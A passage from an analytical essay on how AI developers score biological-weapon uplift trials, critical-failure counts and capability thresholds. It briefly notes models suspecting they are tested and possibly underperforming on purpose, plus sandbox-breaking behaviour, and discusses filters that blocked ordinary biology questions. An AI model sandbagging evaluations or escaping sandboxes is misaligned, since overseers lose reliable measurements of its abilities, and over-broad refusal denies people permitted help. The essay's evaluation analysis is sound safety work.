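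The scorer also needs a basis for choosing the weights. Rodriguez and colleagues' cost estimates for cyberattacks could provide one, but they measure effort, not how often attackers fail. Experts could set the weights instead, but in the laboratory trial they would probably have given too much weight to growing cells. Any set of weights describes what was hard for one kind of actor at one time, and a reader who sees only the final score can't adjust it for a different actor or time.

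### Steps that an attempt has to pass

Under a required-pass rule, an attempt scores zero unless it passes certain named steps. In the table, requiring a pass on the fifth step ranks the two models correctly.

The strictest scoring method gives credit only when an agent completes every step. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for harmless office and computer tasks, which have an average of 9.2 subgoals that must be completed in order. The paper also uses the separate subgoals to find where an agent went wrong. Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal in 75.7 percent of tasks. If all subgoals were equally hard, that would mean passing each one about 97 percent of the time, so a small weakness at each step can make an agent fail a quarter of its tasks.

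In one of Anthropic's biological tests, a model has to design DNA that would both work as intended and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that every model tested could do one or the other but none could reliably do both. If the score had been a simple average of the two requirements, every model could have earned half marks for designs that failed.

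The same test also shows the weakness of this kind of scoring. A required pass makes the whole result depend on one check, so an error in that check does more damage than it would in an average. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model met all five of the test's criteria for one of ten targets. Every model got full marks on two of the criteria, and the models differed on the three that concern whether the DNA would work. But Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may reject valid designs and accept ones that wouldn't function, and plans to drop the test. In the laboratory trial, a required pass on the virus checkpoint would have failed at least four people who went on to produce enough virus.

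Requiring a pass also brings back the problem that led evaluators to adopt partial credit, since weaker models all score zero. Reporting both the partial score and whether the model passed avoids this. Anthropic did something similar in a trial in which 20 biologists with PhDs wrote plans for novel biological work. It decided beforehand that the result would count as important only if the AI group did significantly better and at least some participants succeeded fully. The AI group scored about twice as high as the group without AI. That score alone would have looked much more alarming than the full result, because the experts didn't broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

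### Starting at a later step

Evaluators can also start a system from a prepared point just before the hard step, as Phuong and colleagues did with their milestones and Hong and colleagues did when they gave participants finished DNA for the virus task. This tests the hard step even if the system would have failed an earlier one. It also produces more data. In the six-step example, only about four of ten runs from the beginning reach the fifth step, while all ten runs from a prepared point attempt it.

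A test that starts in the middle usually gives the actor cleaner material than its own earlier work would have, which affected the results in Cuadron and Gupta's coding tests. DeepRed's agents rarely saved intermediate results and often repeated steps, a weakness that wouldn't show if an agent began with tidy notes and a working foothold. Testing parts separately can also miss a conflict between them. In the DNA design test, models met each requirement on its own but not both together. A few complete runs are therefore needed, even if most tests start in the middle.

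### Critical failures in Anthropic's protocol trials

A critical failure is an error that would by itself make a plan fail. Counting such errors suits written plans, which have no observable steps to pass. Anthropic has counted them in a series of trials in which biologists with PhD-level training write a complete laboratory protocol for recreating a virus. Some use a Claude model without its usual safeguards, and others have only the internet.

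The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and its marking scheme. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the scheme as having 96 points and 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. A protocol with one critical failure could earn nearly all the points and still be useless, while a less detailed protocol with none might work.

These trials are separate from an earlier one, in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Ho and Berg point out a possible flaw in how Anthropic scored the earlier trial. The internet group scored 25 percent, and Anthropic set the threshold at five times that, or 125 percent, so nobody could have reached it if scores couldn't exceed 100 percent.

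The table shows the results of the protocol trials. Anthropic's cards give two sets of figures for Opus 4.5.

| Model | Average score, out of 1 | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 9.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, later 0.61 | 5.8, later 5.6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 4.3 | 3 |

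From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the average score rose only from 0.50 to 0.52, while critical failures fell by about a fifth, from 8.4 to 6.6. This suggests that people using Opus 4.6 got more of the essential points right and lost marks on less important ones. If so, the average score does not show the most important part of the improvement. The evidence is weak, because the Opus 4.6 group had only ten people and got one more day than the Opus 4 group.

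### The reported uplifts

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 confirms uplifts of 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5. Each uplift is the AI group's average score divided by the internet group's average in the same trial, which implies that the internet groups averaged 0.27 and 0.34. Anthropic used separate comparison groups because people in the Opus 4.5 trial had twice as much time, and those without AI also scored higher.

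A ratio makes the difference between the models look small. Opus 4 added about 0.22 to the average score and Opus 4.5 added about 0.33, which is nearly half as much again, but the ratio rose by only 8 percent. The ratio is also limited by the internet group's score. When that group scores 0.34, perfect protocols would give an uplift of only about 2.9 times.

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic said that an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of rising capability. Opus 4.5 met neither condition, but it narrowly missed the first. The uplift would have reached 2 if the internet group had averaged 0.334 instead of about 0.339. With 11 people in that group and 10 in the other, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

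The Opus 4.6 card, published about three months later, gives the Opus 4.5 group's average as 0.61 instead of 0.668 and doesn't explain the change. If the internet group's score stayed the same, the uplift would be 1.80 times, slightly lower than for Opus 4. This is another reason the two published ratios can't establish whether uplift rose between these models. The fall in critical failures from 8.4 to 5.6 is larger and still holds after the revision, although the extra time may account for some of it.

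### A stricter limit on critical failures

In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic tightened the condition on critical failures from fewer than 4.5 to fewer than 1.8. It said the new limit better represents the bottlenecks people would face in turning a complex protocol into physical work. Opus 4.6 was far from either limit. Mythos Preview, at 4.3, would have met the old one but not the new one.

The stricter limit makes sense given what a critical failure is. Suppose all 18 errors are equally likely and occur independently. With an average of 4.5 critical failures per protocol, about one protocol in 180 would have none, compared with about one in seven at an average of 1.8. On the same assumptions, the fall in the average from 8.4 with Opus 4 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview would make a protocol without critical failures about 600 times as likely, even though the average is still far from zero.

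Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and the average count doesn't show whether the same ones recur across protocols. If everyone makes the same three errors, no protocol will work, even if people avoid the other fifteen. The average then has the same weakness as equal credit for checkpoints, because progress on the easier errors lowers it without making a sound protocol any more likely. To tell whether this has happened, a reader needs to know how often each error occurred and how many protocols had none.

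Anthropic reports part of this for Mythos Preview. No participant produced a complete protocol. The average result was better than in the Opus 4.6 group, but the best protocol in each group had two critical failures. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself, and these had between three and five critical failures each. The narrow range could mean that the same errors recurred, but five protocols are too few to be sure.

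*Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, uses one of the card's charts to give average scores of 0.27 for the internet group and 0.68 for the model working alone. By the old measure, the model scored 2.5 times as high as people without AI. Yet it made an average of four errors that would each have ruined the procedure. The model alone did about as well as biologists who used it, so the biologists seem not to have caught many of its mistakes.

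Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 didn't need the stronger safeguards it reserves for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, but said its margin for such judgements was narrowing. It also judged that Mythos Preview fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. It based both conclusions on the protocol trials, experts' interviews with the model, and other tests.

Counting critical failures can also understate or overstate the risk. A written protocol with one fatal error might not stop a team that notices the failure, finds the cause and tries again. A protocol with no errors might still fail because nobody on the team can carry it out, and Anthropic says this gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out would remain even with a perfect score. The count also depends on Deloitte's judgement of which errors are fatal, which outsiders can't check because they can't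 see the marking scheme.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on experts who worked through scenarios with the model, and lists no protocol-writing trial among its biological tests. The experts gave separate ratings for how much the model helped and whether the resulting plan was feasible. This has an advantage over a single average, because a model can save an expert a lot of time on a plan that still has a fatal gap. The experts found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward, so the number of critical failures depends on the user as well as the model.

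### Written tests of practical knowledge

Some written tests cover the hard steps directly, with questions about the practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. Each question in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test describes a problem in a laboratory procedure, often with an image, and asks which of several statements about it are true. The questions are meant to be impossible to answer with an internet search. In the version Anthropic uses, a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one.

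Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent, Claude Mythos Preview 57 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 58 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for expert virologists. Differences of a few points between models mean little. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 59 percent to 56 percent before Anthropic updated the way it runs the test, and trailed it by 55 percent to 59 percent afterward.

All-or-nothing marking also affects how large the models' lead over experts looks. Suppose that each question has five statements and that each is judged independently. The models' score of 58 percent would then mean judging about 90 percent of the statements correctly, and the experts' 22 percent would mean about 74 percent. The models would still be clearly ahead, but the gap in knowledge would be much smaller than "more than twice the expert score" suggests. All-or-nothing marking is appropriate if a single wrong belief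 would ruin the experiment, but too strict if the person would soon notice the mistake.

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench requires short written answers, so a model can't work backwards from a list of options. Its questions concern faults in procedures that scientists have used in their own laboratories, including details that aren't available online. This addresses Ho and Berg's objection that a real attacker could look up the correct versions of the protocols in ProtocolQA, an older test that inserts errors into published protocols. By 2025, models had already outscored most individual scientists on OpenAI's related questions about tacit knowledge, but not the experts' consensus answers.

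These tests give better evidence about the hard steps than textbook questions do, but they still measure written answers rather than laboratory work. The person who writes the question has already noticed that something is wrong, picked out the relevant facts and put them into words, which the novices in the laboratory trial had to do themselves. The test also ends with the answer, while in the laboratory a good diagnosis may only lead to the next problem.

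The protocol trials show that even on paper, answering questions is easier than writing a complete protocol. Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but biologists who used it to write a complete protocol still averaged 4.3 critical failures. A protocol writer has to get every important point right, including those that no test question covers.

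### What a report should publish

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests. Its checklist covers the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, a comparison with people, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reporting these would resolve several of the doubts about Anthropic's uplift figures. But the checklist has no item for results by step, so a developer could satisfy it with a single average.

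The following additions would let a reader tell easy progress from hard progress.

| What to publish | What a reader could then check |
|---|---|
| How many attempts reached each step and how many passed it, with and without AI | Whether a higher score came from easy or hard steps |
| How many attempts completed everything, next to the partial score | Whether end-to-end success rose too |
| How often each critical failure occurred, and how many plans had none | Whether a few errors stop nearly everyone |
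| Where attempts started and what the testers supplied | Which parts of the pathway the test skipped |
| Group sizes, time allowed and the spread of individual results | Whether a change between models could be due to chance or to extra time |
| Old and new figures, with the reason, whenever the scoring changes | Whether a trend comes from the model or from the scoring |

Evaluators should name the hard steps before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever step best supports their conclusion. They should still publish the results for all the other steps, because their choice may be wrong or become wrong as models improve.

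Step results would also help people who estimate risk. Anterola and colleagues use a formula that needs a conditional success rate for every phase, and they describe the values in their cyber model as their own illustrative estimates. Measured rates could replace some of these estimates if each were reported with its number of attempts.

Developers have good reason not to describe the hard steps of a biological pathway in public, since a list of common fatal errors could help someone avoid them. It would be much safer for Anthropic to label its 18 critical failures from 1 to 18, without describing them, and publish how often each occurred with each model. Readers would see whether a new model had removed errors that were already rare or one that almost everybody had made. If some details are too sensitive even for this, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an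 independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement with the results.

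## What developers decide when the hard step has not been tested

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how much it helps with the hard steps. Quick tests mostly cover the easier written work. A low score on these tests is reassuring, but the developer can't tell from a high score whether the model is dangerous.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass an easy test 99 percent of the time, and a harmless one 60 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 0.3 percent. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 15 percent.

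As models improve, the test becomes less useful. Once harmless models also pass 99 percent of the time, a pass leaves the estimate at 10 percent. Almost no model fails, so the developer loses its main source of reassurance, even if no model has become more dangerous.

A failure is also less reassuring if the testers didn't get the model's best performance. If a dangerous model would fail one time in five because of poor prompts or too little time, a failure lowers the estimate only from 10 to 5 percent. A model that recognises a test might also deliberately underperform. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested.

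### A more realistic trial

When models pass a test, developers tend to replace it with a harder one, moving from knowledge questions to troubleshooting and then to helping a beginner. After each pass, a sceptic can reasonably say that the real work is harder than the test. If models improve quickly, they may pass every available test before anyone has evidence strong enough to justify an expensive decision.

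Developers could instead decide first what result would justify that decision, then design a trial that could produce it. In one proposal, novices would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, about three months and the use of a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab. They would have to find a method, buy equipment and get past suppliers' customer checks. Anyone who succeeded would receive a large payment. An expert would supervise, and a trusted team could take over any especially dangerous steps. If both groups did well, the result would be alarming, but safeguards on the AI model would do little to reduce the risk.

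The eight-week laboratory trial was similar, but its researchers supplied the laboratory, the materials and some finished DNA. Its completion rates were low, which suggests that a more realistic trial would have to be large. If 6 percent of people succeeded without AI and 12 percent with it, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At $50,000 each, the participants' budgets alone would total $35 million, compared with $1.9 million for the entire earlier trial. A trial of that size would still not test formulation or delivery.

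People also disagree about what result should count as alarming. Some might want strict safeguards if 5 percent of novices succeeded, and others only if 50 percent did. They would need to agree on a threshold before the trial, because afterwards anyone who disliked the result could argue for a different one.

### Precaution before proof

Developers have taken precautions without such a trial. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic had not established that the model provided the amount of uplift those protections are meant for, but said in the model's *System card* (2025) that it could not rule this out.

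OpenAI made a similar choice later that year. It treated GPT-5 as High for biology, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met that threshold (quoted in Anterola and colleagues). It did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The table uses the threshold texts Anterola and colleagues collected, along with Anthropic's later revision.

| Company | Threshold | What the model must do | Decision |
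|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of weapon | Treated as reached since Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic | CB-2, as revised in 2026 | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise in developing novel weapons | Not reached by Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
| OpenAI | High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 treated as High |
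| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the full engineering work alone | Ruled out for GPT-5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |

OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, so a model can still meet the High threshold even if rival AI models already offer the same help.

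### The revised threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's older CB-2 wording covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing to develop novel weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that many models already met this description, taken literally. It added that this reading missed the risk its policy was meant to address, and that it would probably revise the text.

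Anthropic made the revision in version 3.3 of the policy and calls it a clarification. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, summarises the new test in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* as whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

The new wording fits the argument about bottlenecks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare expert talent as "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". A model that saved experts a few days of reading could have met the old wording without easing that limit.

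But the change also affects which models qualify. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. Substituting for an expert is a very demanding standard. In the six-step example, model B made success five times as likely, but it would not count as a substitute for an expert because three in four attempts at the hard step still failed.

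Anthropic has continued to apply strong safeguards to some models it judges to be below CB-2. It said its judgement on Mythos 5.1 carried "some uncertainty" and gave Fable 5.1, the version for general use, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, and Anthropic again applied the expanded safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic also treats as having CB-1 capabilities, got only the protections used for Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*. Knowing which threshold a model has reached is therefore not enough to tell which safeguards it has.

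The newest results show why the decision is difficult. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants said they couldn't have finished in time without it. But no submission in any of these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

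The model therefore saved much more time, but it didn't get experts to a plan that looked likely to work. thezvi agreed that the model probably didn't reach CB-2, but asked what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision. Unless Anthropic states that number in advance, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to CB-2.

### Warning levels short of the threshold

Nobody can ethically test the whole development of a biological weapon, so some step will always remain untested. A developer needs evidence about almost the entire pathway to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold like CB-2, but can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one missing or uncertain step. This favours the verdict "not crossed" even when everyone involved is honest. The developer may still add safeguards, as Anthropic did, but no prior commitment obliges it to.

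A 2026 proposal would keep the existing thresholds and add warning levels between them. Each level would depend on progress at a particular bottleneck, measured with data a developer can collect, such as how long people take in an uplift trial or how often they have to correct the model. The developer would specify the levels and the response to each before seeing any results. Once a model reached a level, the developer would have to explain any decision not to respond.

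The proposal doesn't specify the warning levels, and the choice of measure could determine whether developers respond. Mythos 5.2 would have triggered a response if the warning level had been ten working days saved, but not if it had been a feasibility score of 5.

Critics can reply that such levels might be triggered by progress that makes no practical difference. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 very good at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. If the 15 days saved were mostly reading and calculation, the model may not have helped with the experts' main obstacle. The time saved could still help if the experts used it to make more attempts at overcoming that obstacle.

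Developers could reduce false alarms by basing their response on which steps a model helps with. If it speeds up the easy steps, they could be required to test the hard step, which wouldn't inconvenience ordinary users. They could save broad restrictions for models that show some improvement at the hard step.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research applies when the company can "observe or expect" a certain acceleration, so a forecast can trigger it. In a stock-market filing quoted by thezvi, the company said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A biological threshold worded the same way would let a developer act on a trend before any model had mastered the hard step, provided the developer could measure that step well enough to see the trend.

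### A threshold based on the bottleneck stages

Anterola and colleagues propose a biological threshold that early progress alone could not trigger. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage, with a range for each estimate. A computer would then draw values from these ranges many times, multiplying them each time to get an end-to-end success rate. The model would reach the threshold if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a preset limit, such as a doubling of success, meaning that at least one simulation in ten exceeded that limit.

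The gain would also have to be concentrated in acquisition, formulation and delivery, which they consider the bottlenecks. They include this condition because gains in planning, where models already score near the top of the available tests, could trigger a rule that counted uplift at any stage. Expert-level scores on tests of practical knowledge would be necessary but not sufficient.

A threshold that triggers only on gains at the bottleneck stages avoids the main problem with loose warning levels, but it could miss a real increase in risk. Suppose that AI raises a novice's chance of getting through planning from 0.3 to 0.9, and that one in 1,000 attempts that get past planning succeeds at the later stages. The overall success rate rises from 3 to 9 in 10,000 attempts, and expected harm triples too, other things being equal. The threshold would not trigger, because none of the gain came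 from the bottleneck stages.

Anterola and colleagues are right that a new model can't add much at a stage where earlier models already give nearly all the possible help. But they measure risk against a world without generative AI, so help from earlier models should still count. They also exclude enhancement, a middle stage, as saturated, although they report elsewhere that scores for practical knowledge at that stage could still rise considerably.

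Nobody can apply the threshold yet, because the estimates it requires don't exist. Past attacks are too rare to provide them, and no test covers delivery. The Virology Capabilities Test covers only part of the pathway. Anthropic's expert trials cover more of it, but other researchers can't repeat them. Anterola and colleagues mention a research consortium led by FAR.AI that is working on the problem.

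For cyberattacks, developers could propose a threshold that an outsider can check: completing The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack range, at least once within 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview would both have reached it in April 2026. At the time, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk and added safeguards, while Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold.

The biological proposal also has a gap for smaller attacks. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers incidents that kill more than 50 people, but Anterola and colleagues designed their threshold around attacks with far more victims. They acknowledge that a model could add to the risks the law covers without reaching their threshold.

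### The cost of each mistake

A precaution can be worthwhile even when the danger is unproven. Suppose that, if the model is dangerous, safeguards would prevent a loss 100 times as large as the burden of applying them. They are then worth applying whenever the chance of danger is above 1 percent. In the earlier example, that chance was about 15 percent for a model that passed the easy test and 0.3 percent for one that failed. So the easy test is enough to decide whether to add safeguards, even though it doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

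But the decision depends heavily on the starting estimate. A sceptic who starts at 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent would still be below 0.2 percent after a pass, and could reasonably decline to add the safeguards. The sceptic's main reason for starting so low is the historical evidence about hard steps. The decision also depends on how well the safeguards work. If they would prevent only half of the loss, the chance of danger would have to exceed 2 percent to justify adding them.

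Precaution can block legitimate uses of a model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. This affected people trying to understand their symptoms or lab results, among others. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its filter and cut these diversions by about 85 percent in its tests. Professional researchers still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of virology, toxicology or drug development.

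The disruption to users has since decreased further. Help Net Security reports about 40 percent fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The filter still blocks most biology research, though organisations can apply for access to a less restricted version. It therefore makes sense for a developer that is unsure to start with broad safeguards, provided that it narrows them as testing improves. Fable 5's users had to put up with the broad safeguards for weeks, but Anthropic says the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months.

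Wrongly concluding that a model is safe could do far more harm than wrongly concluding that it is dangerous, especially if people have already downloaded the model and the developer can't recall it. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is below 1 for restricted access and can be above 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify.

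Safeguards can also give false reassurance. The Next Web reports that the biological filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and many of the vendors who vetted them couldn't have screened out even a low-skilled attacker. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But despite its decision to be cautious about Opus 4, the main protection had not covered these users for almost a year.

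Who is trying to misuse a model also matters. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic banned the accounts but said it could not assert that the scientists intended harm. These scientists already had laboratory training, so novices' struggles with lab work are weak evidence about the risk they pose. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic considered Claude Opus 4 too weak to help a skilled user meaningfully with dangerous research, but no longer thinks this about its newer models.

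Even if a model seems to be below the threshold, a developer should therefore strengthen its safeguards when results improve at the step where a particular kind of actor usually fails, though most attempts there may still fail. It should do the same when there is evidence that skilled people are seeking the model's help with that step. It should also be stricter before a release that it can't reverse.

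A developer would have good reason to relax its safeguards if a trial large enough to detect useful help at the hard step found that current models gave experienced users none. Ten failed attempts would be too few to show this. Finding that the models did not help novices would not justify fewer restrictions on requests that mainly interest experts.

If the remaining obstacle is physical, somebody has to maintain it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American policy institute CSIS, recommends that evaluators name the actor, the bottleneck that AI weakens and the physical constraints that remain. It also notes that the US government's update to its framework for screening DNA orders, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later. A developer that relies on such screening to stop misuse should check that suppliers do it before deciding that its own model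 needs fewer safeguards.
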